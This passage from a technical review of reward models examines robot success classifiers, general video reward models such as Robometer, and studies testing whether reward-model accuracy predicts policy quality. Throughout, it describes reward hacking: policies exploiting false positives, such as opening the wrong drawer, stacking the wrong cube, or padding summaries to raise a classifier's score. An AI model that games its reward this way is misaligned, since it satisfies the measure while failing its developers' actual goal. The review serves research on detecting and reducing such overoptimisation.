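The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. If the test images had the same mix of successes and failures as the typical training set, a program that always answered "failure" would score 83%. The 1,200 images come from about ten attempts at the task, so many are nearly identical, and the usual margin of error, which treats them as independent, would be far too small. An attempt at inserting the memory card lasts up to 100 steps and produces a new image at each step. If the classifier misclassified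 1% of failure images as successes, independently of one another, 63% of failed attempts lasting all 100 steps would contain at least one false reward.

Errors on neighbouring images aren't independent, and which images the classifier gets wrong matters more than how many. If it accepts a card that is almost fully inserted, a policy that learns to produce such images still moves the card towards the right place. Training on the extra false positives that the operators recorded would have removed some of the more harmful mistakes.

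People also kept the policy close to good behaviour. Training started with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and in most tasks an operator watched and took over when the robot got stuck. Luo and colleagues measured how much this mattered on three tasks.

| Human help | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flip object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
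| Full system | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The type of reward stayed the same while the human help varied. A classifier with 98% accuracy was sufficient for training the dashboard policy when humans provided corrections, but it was useless without them.

### General reward models and the wrong drawer

Building a separate classifier for every task takes work, so several groups have trained general reward models that use video to rate how well a robot carried out an instruction. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on more than a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot. When they used it to train a policy on a real robot arm, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes, compared with 55% for a policy trained with RoboReward, an earlier model. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while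 RoboReward brought no improvement.

Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to false positives. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

Robometer had a similar weakness. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one above) tested large general reward models on two simulated tasks. In one, the robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a "wrong-object failure" means it pulls the upper drawer further open instead. In the other, it has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a second cube, either blue or nearly the same red, lies nearby.

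They started the main drawer experiment with a policy trained on demonstrations. It opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of 512 test runs and the wrong one in 14.1%. They then trained it further with different rewards, including a control reward based on how far the middle drawer had opened, measured directly in the simulator. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
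|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True drawer opening | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer led to 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than the true reward, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. Three further runs with each reward lowered the estimate to 8.3 points. The success rate improved, so a developer who looked only at that might have missed the increase in wrong-object failures.

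A standard accuracy test would have missed it too. On the starting policy's runs, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were runs in which the robot achieved little, and these are easy to recognise. Against those alone the figure was 91%, and against wrong-object failures it was 54%, barely better than chance. Wrong-object failures made up only 17% of all failures, so they had little effect on the overall score:

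$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85.$$

Luo and colleagues also scored the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all the scores fell to nearly zero. When it was to open the top drawer, Robometer still scored runs that opened the middle drawer higher than runs that opened the top one. Its scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named.

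The same fault affects Robometer's automatic success detector, which ends an attempt when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In 4,464 drawer runs from a simpler version of the experiment, the detector accepted 73% of the successes, 89% of the failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, and 2% of the other failures. Wrong-drawer failures made up about 1,000 of the roughly 2,500 runs it accepted.

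Finally, the team ran the trained policies without further training on a real robot arm with a matching cabinet, 120 times per condition.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the true reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points.

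### Why the mistake grew, and a small classifier that avoided it

With a strong KL penalty, training makes an outcome more common if its average reward is above the average across all the policy's runs. Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all runs together 0.32. Successes and wrong-object failures therefore both became more common, while runs in which the robot did little became less common.

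Before training on the stacking task, the team used this reasoning to predict that wrong stacks would increase in one of three arrangements of the cubes. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the wrong cube competed directly with stacking the right one. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in each of the other two. Training with the true reward eliminated wrong stacks in all three.

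They also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated run, a program puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, re-renders the images and has Robometer score the new version, so a robot gets no credit for opening the wrong drawer. On the drawer task, policies trained this way did about as well as those trained with the true reward. The fix needs a simulator during training, but the resulting policies also made fewer wrong-object failures on the real robot (10.8%).

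*CriticHack* mainly tests large models, but one of its controls was a small success classifier for the drawer task. The team fitted this simple logistic classifier to 384 runs labelled by the simulator, 91 of them successes. They then used it to train from a different starting policy, for which Robometer had raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. The small classifier raised success by 15.8 points, with no clear change in wrong-object failures (−1.2 points, with a margin of error of 2.6).

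A classifier trained on 384 labels from the right task produced a better reward than a model trained on a million recordings. The source of those labels probably mattered a great deal. Three quarters of the runs came from policies in earlier rounds of training, some of which had been optimised against a learned reward, so the classifier learned from the kinds of failure that reinforcement learning tends to produce. Its labels also contained no human error.

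### Which of these conditions hold for text?

The small classifiers that worked each judged one task, often from camera views that the operator had chosen and cropped to the relevant area. A robot arm can change such an image in a limited number of ways, whereas a classifier for tact or helpfulness has to judge almost anything a language model can write. The closest equivalent in text is a narrow check, such as whether a reply gives a delivery date or follows a required format. People rarely disagree about such things, so a few hundred labels might be enough.

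Robot training is also short enough for a person to watch. The memory-card policy learned from 32,000 steps, or at least 320 attempts, with an operator present. A person can't read every output in a typical language-model run, so the policy can exploit a false positive for longer before anyone notices. Language-model developers can do something similar to giving demonstrations by starting with a policy trained on good answers and using a KL penalty to keep the new policy close to it. But people don't step in to correct an answer while the model is writing it, and in the robot dashboard task, demonstrations without corrections produced no successes.

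Robot tasks usually have an end point as well. Once the policy has learned to put the card in its slot, it can increase its reward only by doing so faster. Summarization has no such end point, so a policy can keep adding whatever raises the classifier's score.

Labelling the policy's own mistakes carries over most directly to language models. A developer can have people label the recent outputs with the highest rewards and retrain the classifier on those labels, as Singh and colleagues did with images. This depends on people recognising bad outputs. Anyone can see that a robot has opened the wrong drawer, but both the reader and the classifier may miss one false sentence in a fluent summary.

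## Do more accurate reward models produce better policies?

The most direct way to test whether accuracy predicts usefulness is to train copies of one policy with different reward models and check whether the more accurate reward models produce better policies. This takes many training runs, so most such experiments cover fewer than 20 reward models. Their results conflict, and very few use small datasets.

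### A maze and 200 human choices

Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Reward Learning*, used the least data. Their agent had to find its way through a simulated maze. They generated 100 random paths of 20 steps, showed a person videos of two paths at a time and asked which was better. They trained one reward model on 100 of these choices and another on 200.

They also extracted more information from the same choices. They treated two paths as conflicting arguments about how to behave if the paths were ever more than 0.2 apart in a maze one unit wide. They grouped the compatible paths, ranked the groups using the person's choices, and derived preferences for 4,115 conflicting pairs. For comparison, they trained two more reward models on synthetic preferences calculated from the true reward. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on a test set and the policy's average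 distance from the goal over three training runs.

| Reward | Accuracy | Distance after 15 minutes of training |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | 0.65 |
| 100 human choices | 79.8% | 0.97 |
| 100 human choices, extended to 4,115 | 84.7% | 0.69 |
| 200 human choices | 89.6% | 0.93 |
| 200 human choices, extended to 4,115 | 89.3% | 0.50 |
| 4,115 synthetic preferences | 89.5% | 0.84 |
| 4,115 synthetic preferences, with the same method | 95.4% | 0.75 |

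The reward model trained on 100 choices ranked about 80% of test pairs correctly, but it had overfitted and gave a high reward for moving down near the starting point, so the policy learned only to move down.

Three reward models had accuracies between 89.3% and 89.6%, yet their policies finished at distances of 0.50, 0.84 and 0.93. Across all six learned rewards, the correlation between accuracy and final distance was −0.34. More accurate models tended to bring the agent closer, but with only six models, a correlation this weak could easily be due to chance.

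Distance is also a poor measure of success here. An agent may have to move away from the goal to get around a wall, and the policy trained on the true reward stopped further from the goal than one trained on a learned reward. Ward and colleagues therefore also judged whether each agent moved meaningfully through the maze. They concluded that extending the 200 choices improved the policy, although accuracy stayed the same. A likely reason is that the accuracy test compares whole paths, while the agent chooses single steps. Ward and colleagues' maps of the 100-choice rewards show that the extended version pointed the agent in better directions across the maze.

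### What more labels add

A reward model's accuracy rises slowly as its training data grows. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data added about 1.1 points of accuracy, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 times as many labels to gain 5 points. A test set of 2,000 labels has a margin of error of nearly 2 points, so it couldn't reliably detect the gain from doubling the data.

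The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show how much an extra point of accuracy improves a policy. Stiennon and colleagues' main policies don't show this either, because each was trained with a reward model of the same size, so both models grew together from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues did measure the effect on the policy, by training reward models on different numbers of comparisons labelled by their gold reward model and then optimising a policy against each one. More data produced higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and so improved the policy little. A single pass through four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, but four passes through the same data left it unchanged.

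The threshold of 2,000 doesn't apply everywhere. The comic-strip classifier was trained on about 690 sentences, and the robot classifiers in the previous section mostly on about 1,200 images. Gao and colleagues' reward models were trained for a harder task, comparing pairs of answers that the same policy gave to a wide range of instructions. Larger models didn't need fewer comparisons to get past the threshold, but Gao and colleagues mention that other results at OpenAI contradicted this.

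Gao and colleagues also tested whether reward models with equal *validation loss* are equally robust to optimisation. Validation loss is the usual training loss measured on held-out pairs, so it depends on the model's confidence as well as its ranking. If equal loss did mean equal robustness, a developer could ignore whether a given loss came from a large model with little data or a small model with a lot. They found only "some weak evidence" for this link, using best-of-1,000 sampling instead of reinforcement learning. Even strong evidence wouldn't show that equally accurate reward models are equally robust, since they can have very different losses.

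*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues identified no explicit law for dataset size. A developer therefore can't use their results to calculate how much another 1,000 labels would improve a policy.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment to compare reward models' accuracy with the policies trained on them. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as candidates, which gave 90 pairs.

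For each pair, they measured how much of the possible gain the policy achieved:

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised against the candidate, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised against the gold reward with the same settings. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) without a KL penalty.

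| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation between accuracy and gain | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate candidate | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical. The last row is an average that counts first place as 1, second as 1/2, third as 1/3, and so on. Choosing at random among nine candidates would give 0.31, so choosing by accuracy was clearly better than chance, though it often didn't pick the best candidate. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak and stress that candidates with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

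They also worked out what relationship to expect if true quality and the reward model's errors were independent and normally distributed. Under those assumptions, a reward model with accuracy $a$ on random pairs achieves a fixed share of the best-of-n gain that a perfect reward would bring:

$$\text{share of the gain} = \sin\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14…, not a policy. The same formula holds for the ideal reinforcement learning policy at a given divergence from the starting policy.

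| Accuracy on pairs | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

In this idealised case, accuracy determines usefulness exactly, but with diminishing returns. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% adds 28 percentage points to the share of the gain, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds only 14.

Wen and colleagues' results didn't follow the expected curve closely. The gold score hardly fell, even under strong optimisation, when the reward model with no flipped labels served as gold, but it fell for nearly every candidate when the model with 15% flipped labels did. Ordinary reward models would probably deviate more from the curve, because they also differ in systematic biases such as a preference for length. The ten models in this study shared a base model and training data, and differed mainly through random label errors.

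The correlation depended on which pairs of answers Wen and colleagues used to measure accuracy. For PPO, accuracy predicted the gain best on pairs of a top-ranked answer and a middling one. For best-of-n, accuracy on pairs of a middling answer and a poor one was a better predictor. PPO pushes the policy further than best-of-n does, so it relies more on the reward model's ability to tell good answers from very good ones.

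The choice of prompts also mattered. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the best-of-n gain on those prompts, but only 0.15 with the PPO gain. Drawing the test answers from the policy's own starting model raised accuracy's Spearman correlation with the PPO gain from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered its correlation with the best-of-n gain from 0.75 to 0.64. Expected calibration error barely predicted either gain, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

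### Is moderate accuracy best?

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions. They found that reward models of moderate accuracy produced better policies than the most accurate ones.

One study trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and saved versions of each at different stages of training. It then used each version as the reward for training T5 models of three sizes with PPO. To evaluate the trained T5 models, it scored their outputs with three other reward models, one for each quality.

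| Quality | Training steps | Reward models' accuracy | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2–2,852 | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2–1,256 | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30–5,730 | 44–70% | 70.9% |

Chen and colleagues present the results as three-dimensional surfaces and report no correlation coefficient. They suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting. But a reward model that had overfitted its training data should do worse on held-out examples, and these models' held-out accuracy was high.

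Overtraining could still have affected the results by making the reward models more confident. They differed in training time as well as accuracy, and longer training often makes a classifier more confident without making it more accurate. That would matter most for completeness, where the reward was a continuous score. The settings list one mean and one standard deviation for rescaling this score. If Chen and colleagues used the same values for every version of the reward model, some versions gave much stronger rewards than others. For relevance and factuality, the reward took fixed positive and negative values, so greater confidence alone couldn't have changed its size.

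Chance is another possible explanation. The paper lists a single random seed, and the researchers looked for the best result across many combinations of reward model and training time. If ten reward models were equally useful, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only one time in ten, and the best policy would usually come from one of the many with moderate accuracy. The pattern recurred across three policy sizes, which makes chance less likely. But if the researchers used the same reward models for all three sizes, a reward model that happened to train unusually well or badly would have affected all three comparisons.

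The judges are probably the weakest part of the experiment. They were less than one percentage point more accurate than the best reward model they were assessing. If a judge is wrong on 30% of both good and bad outputs, it shrinks a true difference of 10 points to 4, which noise can easily hide or reverse. A judge that shares a bias with one of the reward models would also favour the policy trained with that model. The experiment shows that the most accurate reward model doesn't always produce the best policy, but it's weak evidence that accuracy beyond some moderate level makes policies worse.

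### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning give different answers

Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling fairly well. *RM-Bench* (2024), an accuracy test for reward models, reports that higher-scoring models also picked better answers to programming and mathematics problems. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this on a much larger scale in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing would score about 25%. They used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven public tests of skills such as mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. The Pearson correlation between benchmark score and average result was 0.87.

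Malik and colleagues used a fairly weak policy, because stronger models got most of the questions right on every attempt, which left the reward models little to choose between. The correlation might have been lower for a policy that scored closer to the maximum on these tests.

PPO training with 17 reward models then produced a very different pattern. Before training, the policy scored 54.1 on average across nine tests. The table uses the published scores for each reward model.

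| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Result of best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 good ones, matched to the policy | 50–69% | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| 3 poor ones, matched to the policy | 6%, 22%, 41% | 38.0, 54.2, 56.4 | 20.8, 39.7, 49.8 |
| 5 good ones, not matched | 66–73% | 54.5–58.5 | 49.2–56.4 |

A reward model is "matched" if it came from the same line of models as the policy and its training prompts resembled those used in PPO. The nine good matched models spanned 19 points in benchmark score but produced almost equally good policies. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5%, and the highest-scoring of the nine produced the seventh-best policy.

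The reward model with the highest score, 72.6%, gave the best result in best-of-16. In PPO, it barely improved the policy and gave the worst result of the 14 good models, but it came from a different line of models than the policy. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues tried a second KL penalty. They don't establish why it matters so much that the reward model and the policy come from the same line. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model within one's own setup, instead of using the model itself.

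They also recorded the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which hides any later decline. A more accurate reward model might have allowed longer training before overoptimisation set in, but this comparison wouldn't show it.

Best-of-n is easier to predict than reinforcement learning because it only chooses among the starting policy's own outputs. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point for a similar gain.

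*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found weaker correlations for both methods. In each of the benchmark's 2,830 pairs, the two answers are similar in general quality, but only one meets a particular user's needs. The study used six reward models with a policy of only half a billion parameters, and another language model judged the policy's answers against each user's criteria. Before training, the policy scored 0.136.

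| Reward model | Average accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model produced the best policy with both methods, but the least accurate produced the second best with both. On questions about art and entertainment, the least accurate model ranked only 48.5% of pairs correctly, slightly below chance, yet PPO with this model more than doubled the policy's score on those questions. The benchmark may have measured the wrong ability for this policy. Such a small policy model could probably improve a lot by giving better answers in general, but Ma and colleagues built the benchmark's pairs so that the two answers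 would hardly differ in general quality.

The Spearman correlations were 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues describe the benchmark as a faithful predictor, mainly because two earlier benchmarks for personalised rewards did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. But with only six models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant. Removing the least accurate model would raise the correlations to 0.70 and 0.90. The paper gives narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, but these don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from comparing so few models.

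### An experiment with human judges

All of these comparisons used software to judge the policies, but Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had nine leading reward models score the same Llama model's answers to 8,000 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. They then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's preferences and collected 12,190 votes on the trained copies from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models.

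Accuracy on human preferences predicted the final ranking better than any other measure tested. On the overall evaluation, its Pearson correlation with the ranking was 0.77, above the 0.67 needed for significance with nine models. But the study compared many measures, so the best one was likely to look good partly by luck. The preferences in the accuracy test also came from Chatbot Arena, so its users' tastes influenced both the test and the ranking.

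The nine reward models scored between 56% and 69% on a separate accuracy test with checkable answers, and their published scores correlate at about 0.60 with the users' ratings. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with those ratings. Users rated four of the nine policies slightly below the Llama model they started from, although the differences were within the margin of error.

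Frick and colleagues trained the policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one in a fixed set of pairs. The reward model scored answers from the starting policy once, before training. The policy therefore could not be rewarded for new outputs that the reward model overrated, which makes this experiment closer to best-of-n than to ordinary reinforcement learning.

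### Why a narrow range weakens a correlation

Frick and colleagues deliberately chose reward models that were hard to tell apart. This makes the experiment realistic, since a developer usually chooses among good candidates, but it also lowers the correlation. If the candidates differ little in accuracy, other differences account for most of the variation in the policies.

Suppose accuracy and usefulness have a correlation of $r$ across a wide range of reward models, with a roughly linear relationship. If an experiment includes only models from a narrower range, so that the standard deviation of accuracy shrinks to a fraction $u$ of its original size, the expected correlation is

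$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 if the spread in the reward models' accuracy is halved, and to 0.32 if it is quartered. An extra point of accuracy still brings the same average gain, and each model's usefulness is as predictable as before.

Malik and colleagues' data show how much the selection can matter. These correlations use their published scores.

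| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Without the three poor ones | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| Good and matched to the policy | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |

For PPO, the correlation between benchmark score and policy quality is strongly positive, but it becomes equally strong and negative without three poor reward models. The researchers had trained at least some of those three on reversed preferences. The negative correlation comes mostly from the five unmatched models, which had high benchmark scores but produced worse policies. Among the nine matched models, the correlation is too weak to distinguish from zero.

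Across the 12 matched models, including the poor ones, accuracy has a correlation of 0.88 with the PPO result. Among the nine good ones, the correlation is −0.26. Their narrower range of accuracy explains only part of this drop, because it should lower the correlation to about 0.5. With only nine models, the rest could be chance, but diminishing returns are a likely reason. Accuracy separated harmful reward models from useful ones, but made little difference once a reward model was good enough for this amount of training.

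Small test sets weaken the correlation further. Suppose the candidate reward models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points around 80%, and the true correlation with usefulness is 0.8. If the developer measures each accuracy on a separate set of 100 labels, the standard error is 4 points, so most of the variation in measured accuracy is noise and the expected correlation falls to 0.36. With 2,000 labels, it would be 0.73.

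Most of these experiments also have too few reward models to reliably detect a moderate relationship. Researchers would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. A weak or statistically insignificant result from six or nine models is therefore compatible with accuracy being quite a good guide, or with it being no guide at all among close candidates. The models also differ in properties other than accuracy, as Razin and colleagues found when they compared it with reward variance.

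### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Comparing reward models' accuracy with the policies they produce only makes sense if the rewards caused the policies to improve, which can't be taken for granted. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with several rewards that carried little or no information about whether an answer was right. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 29.1 points, while rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 and random rewards by 21.4.

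The same rewards often failed with other model families, such as Llama and OLMo, so Shao and colleagues looked for something particular to Qwen. Before training, Qwen wrote out its reasoning as computer code in about 65% of its answers, and those answers were right more often than its others. Training raised the share of answers with code above 90%, even with random rewards.

A random reward can have this effect because of *clipping*, a rule in PPO and GRPO that limits how much an update can change a word's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.9 can reach the lower limit of 0.72 but not the upper limit of 1.08, so clipping restricts decreases in its probability but not increases. Random updates in both directions then tend to reinforce what the model already does most often. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the random reward no longer produced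 reliable gains.

Later work suggested that memorised test problems might explain these results. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of the text of MATH-500 problems, and it completed more than half of them word for word. It couldn't do this with problems published after its release, so it had probably seen the older ones during its original training. They then generated new arithmetic problems that couldn't have leaked. Correct rewards consistently improved the model on these problems, while random and wrong rewards did not. *Exploration v.s. Exploitation* (2025) argues that spurious rewards can sometimes help even without leaked problems, so memorisation may not be the whole explanation.

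Random rewards don't help every Qwen model either. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's calibration experiment, a random reward raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by only 0.6 points. Consistently wrong rewards can also seriously damage a policy, as the worst reward model did in Malik and colleagues' experiment.

A gain after training is therefore not enough to show that a classifier was useful, because part of the gain may come from the algorithm strengthening a behaviour the policy already had. This could also help explain Ma and colleagues' result, where a reward model with near-chance accuracy more than doubled the policy's score. To measure the classifier's contribution, a developer can repeat the training with the classifier's scores shuffled at random among the outputs, and subtract the resulting gain from the original one.

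### How much of this evidence concerns small crowd-labelled datasets?

Very little of it does. For each set of reward models, the table shows where the labels came from and who or what judged the policies.

| Experiment | Reward models | Training labels | Judge of the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | 6, not counting repeated rounds of training | 100 or 200 human choices, or synthetic preferences | Distance to the goal and the agent's movement |
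| Gao and colleagues | Many sizes and amounts of data | Up to 90,000 labels from a gold reward model | The same gold reward model |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Preference data with random flips | Each reward model in turn |
| Chen and colleagues | Versions saved during training | Feedback on 3,853 training questions | Three other reward models |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 for best-of-n, 17 for PPO | Mostly large public preference datasets | Public tests of skills |
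| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Existing general-purpose reward models | A language model with each user's criteria |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Existing general-purpose reward models | Votes by website users |

Ward and colleagues used a small enough dataset, but the choices in it came from one person instead of a crowd, and the task was a simulated maze. Chen and colleagues' dataset is the closest in size among the language experiments, but it also has the least reliable judges. Of the researchers in the table, only Frick and colleagues had a crowd judge the policies, but they tested large reward models that other developers had already trained and tuned.

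Accuracy could predict policy quality better or worse for small classifiers than for large ones. Small classifiers make more errors, so candidates may differ enough in true accuracy to affect the policy, as they did at the low end of Malik and colleagues' range. But their accuracy is harder to measure, and narrow training data leaves more room for errors that a held-out test can't detect. Peng and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, in five GPT-2 runs with small classifiers and human raters, but each run used a different kind of text.

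## Which tests predict usefulness better than accuracy?

Standard accuracy counts all wrong rankings equally, so Shang and colleagues worked out which errors do harm and changed the formula to account for them.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

The push on an output is its probability times its advantage, so a wrong reward on a very rare output has little effect, as in the earlier five-output example. An error in a bad output's reward is also mostly harmless if the reward stays below the policy's average. If the average reward is 0.5 and a bad summary gets 0.3 instead of 0.1, training still makes that summary less likely.

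The best-known harmful error is a high reward for a bad output, which can lead to overoptimisation. A middling reward for a common bad output can also slow training.

An error in the rewards can help training. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with five possible outputs. It starts with a 5% chance of producing the best output and a 50% chance of a mediocre one. The table shows the first push on each output under the true rewards and when the mediocre output wrongly gets the lowest reward.

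| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Push | Reward with error | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | +0.05 | 1 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.40 | **−1** | −0.05 |
| Three bad ones, each | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

Under the true rewards, the mediocre output gets eight times the push of the best one, and the best one's probability falls at first. The policy then gets stuck, because once it produces the mediocre output 95% of the time and the best one 5%, the push on the best output is below 0.01. With the error in the rewards, the policy moves straight towards the best output.

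Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. But the guaranteed delay is modest relative to the total training time. If the best output becomes 1,000 times rarer, the proven ratio between the two training times grows only about 1.7-fold, though the real ratio may grow faster.

They found a similar trap in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb, and gave half the reward for each instruction it followed. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one. In one setting where they rewarded only responses that followed both instructions, the model learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

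### Harm-aware accuracy

In practice, a developer doesn't know the true rewards and can't tell exactly which errors are harmful. Shang and colleagues therefore make one simple change to accuracy, which they call *harm-aware accuracy*. For pairs of a preferred output $y^+$ and a rejected output $y^-$, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\,r(x_i,y_i^-) < \max\big\{r(x_i,y_i^+),\ \bar r(x_i)\big\}\Big],$$

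where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of ten outputs that the policy produces for the same prompt. A wrong ranking no longer counts as an error if the rejected output scores below that average. For example, if the preferred output scores 2, the rejected one 3 and the policy's average is 4, training will discourage both outputs anyway. The measure needs no new human labels, but the developer has to sample and score ten outputs per prompt. It also forgives a low reward for an excellent output, which could be a serious mistake.

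Shang and colleagues tested it by training each of four language models three times with each of 13 reward models. They used ArmoRM as the gold reward model and measured accuracy on 500 of the training prompts. The table gives Spearman correlations with the gain in gold reward, calculated from their published results. It also gives the share of the best possible gain that a developer would lose by choosing the top-scoring reward model.

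| Policy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain lost, accuracy | Gain lost, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy did better overall, but its correlations stayed below 0.4 and one was negative. None of the eight correlations is significant, because with 13 reward models a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.56. The perfect choices for the two Llama models were also partly luck, since the winning reward model led the runner-up by only two prompts out of 500 in one case and four in the other. For Qwen, the new measure equalled ordinary accuracy for 10 of the 13 reward models, probably because this untuned model's outputs scored so low that their average rarely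 made a difference.

The choice of prompts mattered more than the formula. When Shang and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of on the training prompts, the correlation was negative for three of the four policies and reached −0.89 for OLMo.

One of the 13 reward models, InternLM2-1.8B, had an accuracy of 82.8% on the training prompts. It gave OLMo the largest gain but made Llama-3.2-1B much worse. Llama's gold reward fell by 1.95, while each of the other 12 reward models raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT-4 judge preferred the answers Llama gave after this training to the original model's in only 0.9% of comparisons. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict this either, since it placed InternLM2-1.8B in the middle of the ranking for Llama-3.2-1B.

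### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

Some reward models are language models that explain their reasoning before they choose between two answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the quality of those explanations predicts usefulness. In the paper's example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers the kinder reply, but only because that reply has bullet points. A policy trained with such a model might learn to write bullet points instead of kind replies.

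The *fidelity score* is the share of comparisons in which the reward model picks the right answer for the right reasons. To judge the reasons, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares the reward model's explanation with a reference explanation. Gemini also wrote the references, using the correct labels or human reviewers' comments. In a check of 53 explanations, its verdicts largely matched those of human annotators.

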